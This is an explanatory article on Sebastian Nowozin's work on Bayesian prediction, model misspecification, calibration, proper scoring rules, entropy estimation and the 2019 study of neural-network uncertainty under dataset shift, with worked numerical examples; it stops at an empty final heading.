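# Sebastian Nowozin on Bayesian methods and trustworthy machine learning

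## Who Nowozin is and what Bayesian prediction promises

Sebastian Nowozin is a machine learning researcher and Distinguished Scientist at Google DeepMind in London. In *Meet our Alumnus*, a profile on the site tuebingen.ai, he says he joined the Max Planck Institute in Tübingen as a doctoral student in 2006 and graduated in 2009. He then moved to Microsoft Research in Cambridge, England, and worked on computer vision over the following decade. After a period with Google's Brain team in Berlin, he returned to Microsoft from June 2020 to July 2022. He has been at Google DeepMind since 2022, applying AI to the natural sciences. On the homepage he wrote after leaving Microsoft, he names three research interests: using AI to advance science, deep learning algorithms for quantifying uncertainty, and how model misspecification affects estimation and decisions. An example of the scientific work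 is *AlphaEvolve* (2025), a paper he wrote with Alexander Novikov and other colleagues on a coding agent that searches for better algorithms and mathematical constructions. Among other results, the agent found an arrangement of 593 spheres that all touch one central sphere in eleven dimensions, one more than the previous record.

Nowozin's interests in uncertainty and misspecification share a practical concern, which is that a predicted probability is useful only to the extent that it deserves belief. Bayesian statistics treats probabilities as degrees of belief and revises them by a fixed rule as data come in. It offers a detailed account of where such probabilities should come from. Nowozin's blog essays, from 2015 on, and the experiments he published with colleagues between 2019 and 2021 bear on how much of that account holds when models are large and wrong in ways nobody has identified.

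### Averaging over what the data leave open

Bruinsma, Foong and Turner describe the Bayesian procedure in *What Keeps a Bayesian Awake At Night?* (2021). The modeller first writes down a joint probability distribution over everything in the problem, known and unknown, then uses the rules of probability to derive a distribution over the unknowns given the data. The decision comes last, when the user assigns a loss to each possible outcome of each action and picks the action with the smallest average loss.

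Often the unknown is a parameter, a fixed quantity θ that governs how the data arise. The *prior*, p(θ), holds the modeller's beliefs about θ before seeing any data. The *likelihood*, p(D | θ), is the probability of the observed data D for each value of θ. Bayes' rule combines them into the *posterior*, the probability distribution over the unknown parameters after the data have come in:

p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) p(θ) / p(D)

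The denominator p(D) is the sum of the numerator over all values of θ, and dividing by it makes the posterior add up to one.

Suppose a coin's chance of heads is unknown but can only be 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. A fair coin seems more likely before any tosses, so 0.5 gets half the prior probability. The coin then lands heads on all three tosses.

| Chance of heads (θ) | Prior | Likelihood of three heads | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
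|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.008 | 0.0020 | 0.010 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.0625 | 0.325 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.512 | 0.1280 | 0.665 |

Dividing each product by their sum, 0.1925, gives the last column. The predicted chance of heads on the next toss is the average of the three chances of heads, weighted by the posterior: 0.010 × 0.2 + 0.325 × 0.5 + 0.665 × 0.8, or about 0.70. This average is the *posterior predictive distribution*. A common shortcut is to predict with only the most probable parameter value, here 0.8.

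For a single toss, the shortcut gives tails a probability of 0.20 and averaging gives it 0.30. For a run of three tails, the shortcut gives 0.2³, or 0.008, while averaging the probability of the whole run over the three values of θ gives 0.051, more than six times as much. About four fifths of the 0.051 comes from the possibility that the coin is fair. Averaging therefore matters most for events that are rare under the most probable parameter value, and these are often the events people want to forecast. With enough data, the two methods nearly agree. After 24 heads in 30 tosses, θ = 0.8 has 99.4% of the posterior probability, and the posterior predictive probability of heads is 0.798.

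If the prior is accurate, the average is the right answer and the shortcut is overconfident. If a mint produced coins in the proportions of the prior, and we took all the coins that landed heads on their first three tosses and tossed each once more, about 70% would land heads. Aitchison proved a general version of this result in 1975, and Bruinsma and colleagues include it among their arguments for the approach. The theorem uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the expected logarithm of the ratio of true to predicted probability, to measure how far a predicted distribution is from the true one. If the parameters come from the prior and the data from the likelihood, no prediction method has a smaller average divergence than the posterior predictive distribution.

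Much of the case for Bayesian methods rests on coherence, though, which is different from accuracy. In the best-known argument, the Dutch book, someone who gives heads and tails a probability of 0.6 each should be willing to pay 60 pence for a ticket worth £1 on heads and another 60 pence for one worth £1 on tails. They then spend £1.20 and receive £1 whichever way the coin falls. Only odds that obey the rules of probability avoid such sure losses. Cox's theorem derives the same rules from the requirement that different ways of reaching an inference agree, so that updating on all the data at once gives the same result as updating one observation at a time. Savage's theorem starts from conditions on a sensible ranking of decisions and derives the full Bayesian procedure, including choosing the action with the least expected loss.

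None of these three arguments requires the beliefs to be true. Bruinsma and colleagues point out that the framework, as they formulate it, has no notion of a true model and deals only with a person's own beliefs and how that person updates them. Two of their other arguments, Aitchison's theorem and a consistency result of Doob's, do concern how well the method performs against a real process. Doob's result is that the posterior very often concentrates on the true parameter value as data accumulate. Both results assume that the model contains the true process.

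### When every candidate is wrong

*Misspecification* occurs when no parameter value makes the model match the process that produced the data. In the coin example, this would happen if the three candidate values and the prior stayed the same but the real chance of heads were 0.65, so that none of the candidates was right. If 1,000 tosses then gave 650 heads, Bayes' rule would still produce an extremely confident posterior, with odds of about eight million to one in favour of the fair coin. The posterior predictive probability of heads would be 0.50 to many decimal places, although 65% of the tosses were heads.

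The posterior does not show whether the candidates explain the data well, because the likelihoods affect it only through their ratios. If all three likelihoods were a million times smaller, p(D) would shrink by the same factor and the posterior would be the same. More data make this worse in one respect, because they strengthen the preference for the least bad candidate, and anyone who looks only at the posterior cannot distinguish that from learning.

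An analyst who compares the model directly with the data can easily find the problem. A fair coin gives 500 heads on average in 1,000 tosses, and 650 is more than nine standard deviations above that, so the p-value (the probability, if the model is right, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed) would be tiny. But this check is not part of updating by Bayes' rule, so the analyst has to decide to do it.

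A prior covering every bias from 0 to 1 would have fixed this problem, because the posterior would settle near 0.65. But it would not fix other errors. Suppose a machine always lays the coin down alternately, heads then tails. A model assumes that the tosses are independent and that every bias is equally likely beforehand. After 50 heads in 100 tosses, it predicts heads with probability 0.5. As the record grows, the posterior narrows around 0.5, even though a child watching the machine could call every toss correctly.

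The mistake here is in an assumption made before choosing the prior. Bruinsma and colleagues include in their review of the foundations de Finetti's theorem on exchangeability, the belief that the order of the observations does not matter. Anyone who holds that belief can represent the data as independent draws governed by an unknown parameter with a prior over it. The alternating machine's only pattern is in the order of its tosses, so the theorem does not support the model. Anybody can see this in a short sequence of coin tosses, but an equivalent mistake may be invisible in a model of medical images or factory sensors, where some mistake of this kind is nearly always present.

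### Calibration and the cost of a wrong probability

A model is *calibrated* if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the events to which it gives a probability of 80% happen. Calibration is a property of a collection of forecasts, since a single forecast of 80% followed by a failure doesn't show whether the model is calibrated. The coins from the mint were an example. Posterior predictive probabilities are guaranteed to be calibrated when the prior and likelihood match the process that generates the data, but not when the model is misspecified.

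The harm comes from worse decisions. Suppose an engineer must choose whether to stop a machine for inspection. The loss is 9 units for missing a fault, 1 for a false alarm, and 0 for a correct choice. If the probability of a fault is p, the expected loss is 9p for leaving the machine alone and 1 − p for stopping it. Stopping is better when 9p exceeds 1 − p, which happens when p exceeds 0.1.

Now suppose the true probability of a fault is 0.2, but the model outputs 0.02. The engineer reasons correctly from the model's output and leaves the machine running. The expected loss is 0.2 × 9 = 1.8, whereas stopping would have reduced it to 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. Over a thousand such machines, the mistake adds about 1,000 units of expected loss. The engineer's calculation gives no reason to doubt the decision, because at a fault probability of 0.02 the expected loss appears to be 0.18 for running and 0.98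 for stopping, about five times as much.

An error of similar size in the other direction might do no damage. If a model outputs 0.6 where the truth is 0.2, the engineer still inspects the same machine, because both numbers are above the threshold. For a single user with fixed costs, it is therefore mostly calibration near the threshold that matters, but the next user may have different costs. Bruinsma and colleagues describe doing inference first and introducing losses afterwards, which is attractive because a single set of probabilities can then serve every later decision. However, any errors in the model are also passed on to the people who choose the losses.

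Calibration alone does not make forecasts good. The model of the alternating machine gave heads a probability of 0.5 each time, and half the tosses were heads, so its forecasts were calibrated but useless. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 machines each have a fault probability of 0.2 and the other 600 have a probability of 0, so that the overall rate is 0.08. A model that assigns 0.08 to every machine is calibrated, but 0.08 is below the threshold, so the engineer inspects none of them and the 80 expected faults cost 720. A model that assigns each group its correct probability leads the engineer to inspect the 400, at a cost of 320 in false alarms. Good forecasts have to distinguish cases as well as match frequencies. Proper scoring rules, which give forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe, reward both.

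### Neural networks with a posterior over their weights

A neural network is a function with very many adjustable values, called weights. Ordinary training searches for one set of weights that fits the data well, and the network then uses that set to make predictions. Many networks output probabilities, but these come from that single set of weights, just as the shortcut for the coin kept only the value 0.8. Quite different sets of weights may fit the training data about equally well but give different predictions for a new case.

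A *Bayesian neural network* predicts with a posterior over its weights instead of one trained set. Its prediction for an input x is the average of the predictions that all the weight settings w would make, each weighted by its posterior probability:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

The engineer's problem shows this hope most clearly. Suppose the posterior gives 60% probability to weights under which the fault probability is 0.02 and 40% to weights under which it is 0.5. Using only the most probable weights, the engineer would leave the machine running. The average is 0.6 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.212, which is above the threshold, so the engineer stops the machine. But averaging only accounts for disagreement among the weight settings that the model allows, so it doesn't correct an error they all share.

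The average took three multiplications for the coin, but nobody can compute it exactly for a network. Even if each of a million weights could take only two values, there would be 2 to the power of a million settings, a number with more than 300,000 digits. Computing p(D) for Bayes' rule would require a sum over all of them. Real weights vary continuously, so the sum becomes an integral over a million dimensions. That integral has no formula because the network's output depends on its weights in a complicated, nonlinear way.

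Practitioners therefore approximate the posterior. In *variational inference*, they choose a family of simple distributions and adjust its settings to match the posterior as closely as possible. A popular family gives each weight an independent normal distribution, which requires only a mean and a spread per weight but ignores any dependence between weights. *Markov chain Monte Carlo* methods take a random walk through the space of weights, designed to visit each region in proportion to its posterior probability in the long run. Predictions then average over the settings visited. A finite walk may miss important regions, and with large datasets researchers usually estimate each step from a small batch of examples, which adds further error. Nowozin's own work on approximation includes a 2019 paper with Anqi Wu and others on variational inference for Bayesian neural networks and a 2020 paper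 with Jakub Swiatkowski and others on a more compact form of the independent normal distributions. dblp's *Sebastian Nowozin*, his entry in the computer science bibliography, lists both.

The prior is also hard to choose, because hardly anyone has an opinion about an individual network weight the way they do about a coin. The usual choice, made largely for convenience, is a normal distribution centred on zero for every weight, and it is hard to work out what that implies about the functions the network computes. So when a Bayesian neural network predicts badly, the cause may be a misspecified model, including its prior, or an approximation that is far from the posterior, and we can't tell which from the bad predictions alone.

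## Blog essays on scoring beliefs, checking models and estimation

Nowozin's September 2015 blog essay *How good are your beliefs?* discusses how to measure the quality of predictions, which is necessary before asking why a model predicts badly. The essay's second part is a quiz on how well readers know the limits of their own knowledge. The same scoring works for people and models because both can state beliefs as probabilities and both can be overconfident.

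### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 0.7, and the penalty is the distance between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for rain and 0 for no rain. Stating 0.7 gives an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. Stating 1 gives 0.30, so the forecaster does best by overstating the chance of rain.

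Squaring the distance removes the temptation. The expected penalty is then 0.21 for stating 0.7 and still 0.30 for stating 1. In general, for a forecaster who believes p and states q, it is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The forecaster cannot change the term p(1 − p), and (q − p)² is zero only if q equals p. Under a *proper scoring rule*, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. The squared penalty, or Brier score, is proper. So is the logarithmic penalty, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened.

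The same algebra ranks forecasters by accuracy. *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), a set of teaching notes, has an exercise about two people who forecast a long series of events that each have probability p. One believes the probability is p and the other believes it is a different value, q. Under any proper rule, the one who believes p gets the better score in the long run, and under the Brier score the gap averages (q − p)² per forecast.

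According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), McCarthy worked out the general form of proper scoring rules for finitely many outcomes in 1956, and Gneiting and Raftery completed the theory for general outcomes in 2007. Economists and other social scientists have long used these rules to elicit people's opinions. There are infinitely many proper rules, and they penalize mistakes very differently. If it rains after a forecaster gave rain a probability of zero, the forecaster loses 1 point under the Brier score and an infinite amount under the logarithmic score. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) therefore treats properness as one important requirement among several, because it aims to make people better forecasters as quickly as possible.

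### A score for intervals

Writing down a probability distribution for a quantity is laborious, so Nowozin's quiz asks for two numbers. The lower one, L, should have a 10% chance of being above the truth, and the upper one, U, a 10% chance of being below it. This assumes that beliefs have a single peak, so someone who thinks a church was built either around 1300 or around 1900 can't express that belief with one interval.

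Gneiting and Raftery had already published a proper score for intervals, which adds a charge for the width to a charge for the distance by which the truth falls outside. Its drawback is that the score comes in the units of the question. In a quiz that asked about both populations and horsepower, the populations would decide the result. Nowozin therefore uses ratios. If x is the true value and α is the chance that the forecaster should leave on each side, here 0.1, the penalty is

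α log(U/L), plus log(L/x) if x is below L, or log(x/U) if x is above U.

The logarithms are natural, and lower scores are better. Converting horsepower to kilowatts leaves the score unchanged. The formula only makes sense for positive quantities.

To see why the rule is proper, suppose the forecaster raises log U by a small amount δ. The penalty for width always rises by αδ, and the penalty for missing falls by δ if the truth lies above U. Raising U therefore lowers the expected penalty until the probability that the truth lies above U falls to α. The same reasoning determines L. Nowozin's appendix instead proves that the rule is proper by showing that it is a case of Gneiting and Raftery's general formula for scoring quantiles, with the quantity replaced by its logarithm.

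His example is the maximum horsepower of a 2015 Audi R8. He chose 200 as the lower end and considered, for the upper end, that the manufacturer might want to pass 500 for marketing. The true figure is 570. An upper end of 510 gives the score he reports, 0.205.

| Interval (horsepower) | Charge for width | Charge for missing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 to 510 | 0.094 | 0.111 | 0.205 |
| 200 to 600 | 0.110 | 0 | 0.110 |
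| 400 to 450 | 0.012 | 0.236 | 0.248 |
| 550 to 600 | 0.009 | 0 | 0.009 |

Raising the interval's upper end from 510 to 600 would have added 0.016 for width and removed a penalty of 0.111 for missing the truth. The interval from 400 to 450 has the worst score of the four because its upper end is too low by a larger factor, even though its lower end is much closer to the truth than 200 is.

Nowozin tried the twelve-question quiz on a few volunteers and then suggested bands for the average score: up to 0.1 is expert, up to 0.2 proficient, up to 0.5 good, up to 1 medium, and above 1 fair. Someone whose intervals all contain the right answer averages 0.1 if the upper ends are about 2.7 times the lower ends. The bands measure knowledge as well as calibration, since someone who knows little about the topics and honestly gives wide intervals will end up in one of the weaker bands.

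To check calibration alone, Nowozin counts hits, the intervals that contain the true value. Each interval should do so 80% of the time, so he tells readers to expect about eight to ten hits in twelve. He warns that most people who don't regularly work with probability will get fewer because they are overconfident. Twelve questions are too few to tell whether one person is overconfident. Someone whose intervals contain the true value only 60% of the time still gets eight or more hits about 44% of the time. A perfectly calibrated person gets between eight and ten only 65% of the time, and otherwise usually gets eleven or twelve. With a hundred questions and a pass mark of 71, each of these two people would be misclassified less than 2% of the time.

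The count gives an honest player useful feedback, but it is also easy to game. A player who answers ten questions with "between one and a billion" and the other two with something absurd will almost certainly score ten hits. Only the interval score gives players a reason to be honest, because it penalizes each of those ten answers by 2.07, which puts the player far below the lowest threshold.

### Three p-values for a Bayesian model

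A score can rank two models, but no fixed threshold separates a sound model from a misspecified one, because a poor score may mean that the model is wrong or that the events are hard to predict. In another blog essay, *Bayesian P-Values*, Nowozin looks at tests that compare a single model with the data.

All of them start from a test statistic T, which is a number that summarises a dataset, such as its average or its largest value. Call its observed value t. The classic p-value is the probability that a new dataset X drawn from the model would have a statistic at least as large:

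p = Pr(T(X) ≥ t | θ)

This needs a value for the parameter θ, and in a Bayesian model θ is unknown. The *posterior predictive p-value* deals with that by averaging over the posterior:

p = ∫ Pr(T(X) ≥ t | θ) p(θ | x) dθ

Here the observed data x are used twice, first to form the posterior and then to supply the value t that the model has to explain. Because the model has already adapted to the data, they appear less surprising under it than they should.

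The effect can be very large. Suppose that, in a model, measurements are normally distributed around an unknown mean μ with a standard deviation of 1, and the prior for μ is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Ten measurements then average 5. Under the prior, the probability of an average that high was about one in a million. But the posterior for μ is centred at about 4.5, so the probability that ten new measurements would average 5 or more is 0.15. This is the posterior predictive p-value, and it is well above the usual threshold of 0.05. The observed average would have to reach 7.9 before the p-value fell below that threshold.

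Statisticians call such a test conservative because it raises an alarm less often than its threshold suggests. Some adaptation of this kind occurs in almost any fitted model. The blog post *Bayes is guaranteed to overfit* (2023) discusses a claim that it happens for every model, prior and data point, and finds only degenerate exceptions, such as a model with no unknown parameters. The coin that could have a chance of heads of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 is a small example. After three heads, the model gives heads a probability of 0.70. When it predicts one of those three tosses from the other two, it gives heads a probability of only 0.65.

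The *partial posterior predictive p-value* removes the double use. It has the same form as the posterior predictive one, but in place of the posterior it uses a distribution proportional to

p(x | θ) p(θ) / p(t | θ)

Dividing by p(t | θ) removes the statistic's information about θ, so that only the rest of the data inform the parameter. In the example with ten measurements, the average contains all the data's information about μ, so removing it leaves only the prior, and the p-value returns to one in a million. But the analyst must know how T is distributed for each value of θ, which is easy for the average of normal measurements and hard for most statistics of a large model.

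Any of these p-values can also miss a misspecified model because it measures only one tail. For example, a test might assume normal data with a standard deviation of 1 and compute how often the model would produce ten observations bunched at least as tightly as the real ones. Its typical p-value drops below 0.05 once the true standard deviation is less than about 0.63. If the true standard deviation is well above 1, nearly every simulated dataset is bunched more tightly than the real one, so the p-value climbs towards 1 even though the model is wrong.

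The test misses the more dangerous error, which is overconfidence. If the true spread is 0.5, the model's predictions are needlessly vague, but if it is 2, the range that the model expects to hold 95% of new observations holds only 67% of them. A two-tailed version would detect a spread of 2 about 85% of the time, even with ten observations. Anyone who uses a p-value to detect overconfidence therefore has to choose a statistic and a tail that respond to it, which requires some idea in advance of how the model might be wrong.

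### Whether prediction needs such checks

Such checks matter for science, but the case for them is weaker when the goal is prediction. Scientists usually fit a model to learn about the process that produced the data, such as how fast a drug leaves the blood. If the model is wrong, the parameter may not correspond to anything real, however well the curve fits. People who only want predictions can score the model on data they set aside. If it predicts those data better than the alternatives do, a small p-value is of little use to them. They could have guessed that the model was misspecified, since nearly all models are, and the test doesn't supply a better one.

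He makes an exception for systems that are allowed to decline to predict, but thinks the gain is limited to cases in which the model is certain and wrong. Suppose the engineer who loses 9 units for a missed fault and 1 for a false alarm can also call a specialist, who will settle the question at a loss of 0.5 units. Calling the specialist has the lowest expected loss when the probability of a fault is between about 0.06 and 0.5. If the model outputs 0.2, the engineer calls the specialist anyway, and a warning about the model would not change the decision. If the model outputs 0.02 when the truth is 0.2, the engineer leaves the machine running at an expected loss of 1.8. A warning would lead the engineer to call the specialist instead, reducing the expected loss by 1.3.

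The argument's weak point is its reliance on held-out data, which may not resemble the data the model is later used on. A hospital can set aside a fifth of its scans and get an excellent score on them, but they come from the same machines and patients as the training scans. The score is therefore little guide to how the model will perform at a second hospital with other machines. If the model fails there, the diagnoses that would reveal the failure may arrive months after doctors have acted on its predictions. A test that compares incoming scans with what the model predicts they should look like needs no diagnoses and could detect the problem on the first day.

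This objection seems right to me as far as it goes, but it only helps tests that run on the new data.

A p-value from the first hospital's scans is no more informative about the second hospital than the held-out score is. The test also needs a model of the scans themselves, but most classifiers only model the diagnosis given the scan.

### Errors in the computation

A sound model can still give bad answers if the computation is poor. In June 2013 Nowozin gave a 45-minute tutorial at Microsoft Research on Monte Carlo methods, which use random samples to estimate a quantity that nobody can calculate exactly. He posted the transcript on his blog in 2015 as *History of Monte Carlo Methods*. His main example is a chain on a square grid that may not cross itself, a crude model of a protein. The average distance between its ends can be estimated by growing chains at random and discarding those that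 cross themselves. This works up to about 30 links. At that length only about 15 in a million attempts produce a valid chain, and the confidence interval becomes very wide.

Steering each chain away from collisions extends the method to about 60 links. However, steering favours compact shapes, so each chain needs a weight to correct for that. In the second part of *History of Monte Carlo Methods*, Nowozin grows 50 chains and shows that after 100 steps only five have weights noticeably above zero. The *effective sample size* estimates how many equally weighted samples the weighted chains are worth. For 5,000 chains it fell almost to one, so the estimate depended on far fewer chains than the number grown. To correct this, he drops low-weight chains and duplicates high-weight ones whenever the effective sample size falls below 2,500.

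The third part of *History of Monte Carlo Methods* covers Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of random-walk methods that researchers also use to explore a posterior over network weights. It ends with simulated annealing, which uses a random walk to search for the highest value of a function f. The walk visits a state x with probability proportional to exp(f(x)/T), where T is the *temperature*. All states are almost equally likely when T is high, but as T falls, the probability concentrates on the states with the highest values. Nowozin used this method to fold a chain of elements, lowering T gradually over 100,000 steps, and got 21 contacts between mutually attracting elements, compared with 23 in the best possible fold.

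### Entropy estimates that run low

Some estimates are wrong on average even when the samples are perfect. Entropy measures how unpredictable a random outcome is. In bits, it equals −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the possible outcomes, where p is the probability of each. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. The obvious way to estimate entropy is to put the observed frequencies into this formula, which gives the plug-in estimate.

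Two tosses of a fair coin agree half the time, giving observed frequencies of 1 and 0 and an entropy estimate of 0 bits. Otherwise they differ, and the estimate is 1 bit. The average estimate is 0.5 bits, half the true value, although the estimated frequency of heads is right on average. Entropy is highest when the probabilities are equal and falls in either direction, so chance deviations in the frequencies lower the estimate.

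A classic fix, the Miller–Madow correction, adds (K − 1)/2N nats to the estimate, where K is the number of possible outcomes, N is the number of samples, and a nat is about 1.44 bits. For the two tosses this adds 0.36 bits and brings the average to 0.86. No formula can be exactly right on average for every coin. With two tosses, the average of any estimate is a quadratic function of the chance of heads, and the entropy curve isn't quadratic. *On Generalized Schürmann Entropy Estimators* (Grassberger, 2021) reports estimators with no bias, but only for special settings of their parameters.

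A histogram can give a misleading estimate of a continuous quantity's entropy, because the histogram's entropy grows as the bins get finer. In *Estimating the Entropy of Gaussians*, Murrell (2019) draws 10,000 values from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.25 and computes the entropy of their histogram as 1.66 natural units. The exact formula for the distribution gives 0.03. Most of the gap comes from the width of the bins, about 0.2. Murrell also uses an estimator designed for normal data, and refers readers to Nowozin's blog post on the entropy of a normal distribution for details.

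In *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions*, Arora, Meister and Cotterell (2022) cite Nowozin's 2015 writing on how hard entropy is to estimate from raw data, and measure how much the choice of method matters. They treated the word frequencies of five languages as the truth, drew samples of 100 to 100,000 words, and compared each estimate with the true entropy. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which gives extra weight to outcomes that a sample could easily have missed, did best below about 2,000 words, but on larger samples it overestimated entropy and eventually did worse than the plug-in estimate. All the other corrections beat the plug-in estimate at every sample size. With more data, a Bayesian method by Nemenman and colleagues was usually best. An older Bayesian method puts a fixed prior on the word probabilities, and that prior almost determines the estimate when there are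 many possible words. Nemenman and colleagues instead use a prior that makes all entropy values about equally likely.

The bias can also make unrelated variables appear related. Researchers often measure how much one variable reveals about another by calculating how much the second variable's entropy falls once the first is known. Suppose 1,000 people each toss a fair coin twice. The estimated entropy of all 2,000 tosses is close to 1 bit, but the estimates for each person average about 0.5 bits, so knowing who tossed the coin appears to provide half a bit of information about the result.

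Arora and colleagues found inflation of this kind when they repeated a study of whether the grammatical gender of inanimate nouns is related to the adjectives people use with them. Replacing the plug-in estimate with that of Nemenman and colleagues cut the measured association from 20.5% to 10.5% of its possible maximum in Spanish, and from 45.3% to 34.8% in Arabic. The association remained statistically significant in five of the seven languages, including all four from the original study.

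## The 2019 test of uncertainty under dataset shift

The two hospitals with different machines are a case of *dataset shift*, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, compared how seven ways of getting probabilities from neural networks perform as the shift grows. Nowozin was one of nine authors, all at Google Research or DeepMind. They wanted to know which methods remain trustworthy under shift, and whether good calibration on familiar data predicts the same on shifted data.

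### Images, text and advertising data

The image tests used three standard collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (photographs in a thousand classes). The researchers rotated the digits or slid them sideways by increasing amounts. They applied 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, to the photographs at five intensities, which gave 80 shifted versions of each photographic test set. The distortions didn't change the correct labels, so the researchers could count right and wrong answers at every intensity.

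The advertising data contained 37 million examples from a public contest to predict clicks on ads. Each example has 26 categorical features. The researchers replaced each category with a random one with some probability, and raised that probability to increase the shift. This roughly imitates categories that appear and disappear over time.

For text, the researchers trained a network to identify which of ten internet discussion groups a post came from. They then gave it posts from ten other groups and sentences from an unrelated collection. None of its ten possible answers could be right for these, so the researchers checked whether its confidence dropped.

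### The methods

An ordinary network gives each class a raw score and converts the scores into probabilities. *Temperature scaling* divides the scores by a constant T before the conversion. If two classes have scores of 4 and 0, the first gets a probability of 98% without scaling and 88% with T = 2. The user picks the T that gives the best log loss on held-out data that resembles the training data. Scaling doesn't change the ranking of the classes, so accuracy stays the same.

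*Dropout* switches off random parts of a network during training. The version in the comparison also does this at prediction time and averages the results of many runs, 128 for the photographs. Variational inference here used independent normal distributions over the weights. The researchers also tried versions of dropout and variational inference that reduce computation by putting randomness only into the network's last layer. A *deep ensemble* averages the predicted probabilities of several networks trained separately from different random starts. Here it had ten networks, each trained on all the training data.

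### Three measures of a forecast

*Log loss* is the average logarithmic penalty. The Brier score in the paper's tables is the squared error summed over all classes, so it runs from 0 to 2. *Expected calibration error* is the gap between average confidence and accuracy within groups of predictions with similar confidence, averaged across the groups and weighted by group size.

Suppose a model sorts 100 pictures into two classes with 90% confidence each time. It is calibrated if it gets 90 right. If dataset shift cuts that to 60 while its confidence stays the same, its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 30 percentage points.

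| Measure | 90 right | 60 right |
|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | 0 points | 30 points |
| Log loss | 0.33 | 0.98 |
| Brier score | 0.18 | 0.66 |

A model that had lowered its confidence to 60% would have had a Brier score of 0.48 on the shifted pictures. So 0.30 of the rise comes from lost accuracy, which adjusting confidence cannot fix, and 0.18 comes from overconfidence. Expected calibration error measures only the overconfidence. But it is not a proper scoring rule, and the useless forecasts for the alternating coin machine would get a perfect 0.

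### What held up

Accuracy and calibration got worse for every method as the shift increased. The table gives medians over the shifted versions of each dataset, with calibration error (ECE) in percentage points. Lower values are better throughout.

| Method | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-10 Brier | ImageNet ECE | ImageNet Brier | Ads ECE | Ads Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 12.7 | 0.425 | 10.2 | 0.733 | 9.7 | 0.385 |
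| Temperature scaling | 4.9 | 0.392 | 7.2 | 0.726 | 11.3 | 0.391 |
| Dropout | 3.4 | 0.349 | 4.3 | 0.754 | 8.5 | 0.373 |
| Dropout, last layer | 13.6 | 0.416 | 7.1 | 0.723 | 10.0 | 0.379 |
| Variational inference | 6.4 | 0.363 | – | – | 25.4 | 0.512 |
| Variational, last layer | 13.5 | 0.431 | 10.6 | 0.766 | 12.7 | 0.396 |
| Deep ensemble | 3.7 | 0.299 | 3.2 | 0.667 | 10.0 | 0.366 |

Good calibration on familiar data usually did not carry over to shifted data. Temperature scaling is the clearest case, because it corrects the overconfidence found on familiar data with a single constant, which stays the same when the data change. Its calibration error was at most 2.2 points on the quarter of distorted CIFAR-10 sets where it did best, and at least 18.0 points on the quarter where it did worst. The corresponding figures for the ensemble were 3.1 and 11.0. On the advertising data, temperature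 scaling did worse than the unadjusted network.

The ensemble held up best overall, with the lowest median Brier score and log loss on all three datasets. It also did best on the text. Dropout had a slightly lower calibration error than the ensemble on CIFAR-10 and the advertising data, and a better Brier score once the researchers randomised more than 60% of the advertising categories. Ovadia and colleagues write that dropout consistently beat temperature scaling on the photographs, but their ImageNet figures support this only for calibration error. Dropout's Brier score and log loss there were worse than even the ordinary network's.

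Variational inference had the lowest accuracy on undistorted MNIST digits but the best Brier score on heavily shifted ones. The team had difficulty getting it to work on larger problems, and on the advertising data its log loss was 7.48, worse than the 0.69 from giving each outcome a 50% probability. A researcher who had tested only on MNIST would have recommended it without seeing these problems.

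Most of the benefit of an ensemble came from the first five networks, although going up to 50 still helped a little. To check whether the ensemble did better only because it had more weights, the researchers doubled the number of filters in the ordinary and dropout networks. The larger networks did no better under medium or heavy shift. Five networks still need five times as much computation and storage as one. The ensemble was the best method, but it could still be overconfident. In a further test, the researchers mixed DNA sequences from ten familiar kinds of bacteria with sequences from 60 unfamiliar ones. The ensemble was right on fewer than 65% of the sequences to which it assigned at least 90% confidence.

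Balaji Lakshminarayanan, a co-author, had introduced deep ensembles with colleagues in 2017. The team published its code and the models' predictions, so others could check the comparison.

### Why averaging works without Bayes' rule

Training pushes all the networks in an ensemble towards the same answers on the training examples, but they can disagree on other inputs. Suppose five networks are given a badly distorted picture of a cat. Three give "cat" a probability of 0.99 and two give it 0.01. Each network's prediction is highly confident, but the ensemble's average probability is only 0.60.

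Some simple algebra explains why this improves the score. If qᵢ is the probability that network i gives to what actually happened, and q̄ is the average of these probabilities, then

(1 − q̄)² = average of (1 − qᵢ)² − variance of the qᵢ

For the cat, the average squared penalty is 0.39 for the five networks and 0.16 for the ensemble. The difference, 0.23, is the variance. This identity holds however the networks were produced, so it requires neither a prior nor a posterior. It guarantees that the ensemble's Brier score is at least as good as the average of its members' scores, and that the gain is largest where the members disagree most. Calibration has no such guarantee. If every member is calibrated, averaging tends to make the ensemble underconfident, and if all five make the same mistake, averaging leaves it unchanged.

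Defenders of the Bayesian approach reply that an ensemble itself approximates Bayesian averaging. Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights searches for a peak of the posterior. Variational inference usually describes the area around one peak, whereas separately trained networks can reach several. Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023) adopt this view in *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, treating the ensemble as a posterior concentrated on a few points.

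This interpretation explains why different starting points matter, but the approximation is crude. An ensemble weights every network equally, while Bayes' rule would weight each region by its posterior probability. Seligmann and colleagues also compared several methods on CIFAR-10, using a Markov chain Monte Carlo run that took a great deal of computation as a stand-in for the true posterior. Some modern approximations around a single peak came closer to it than deep ensembles did. It is therefore doubtful that ensembles succeed because they are close to the posterior.

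### Real shifts and pretrained models

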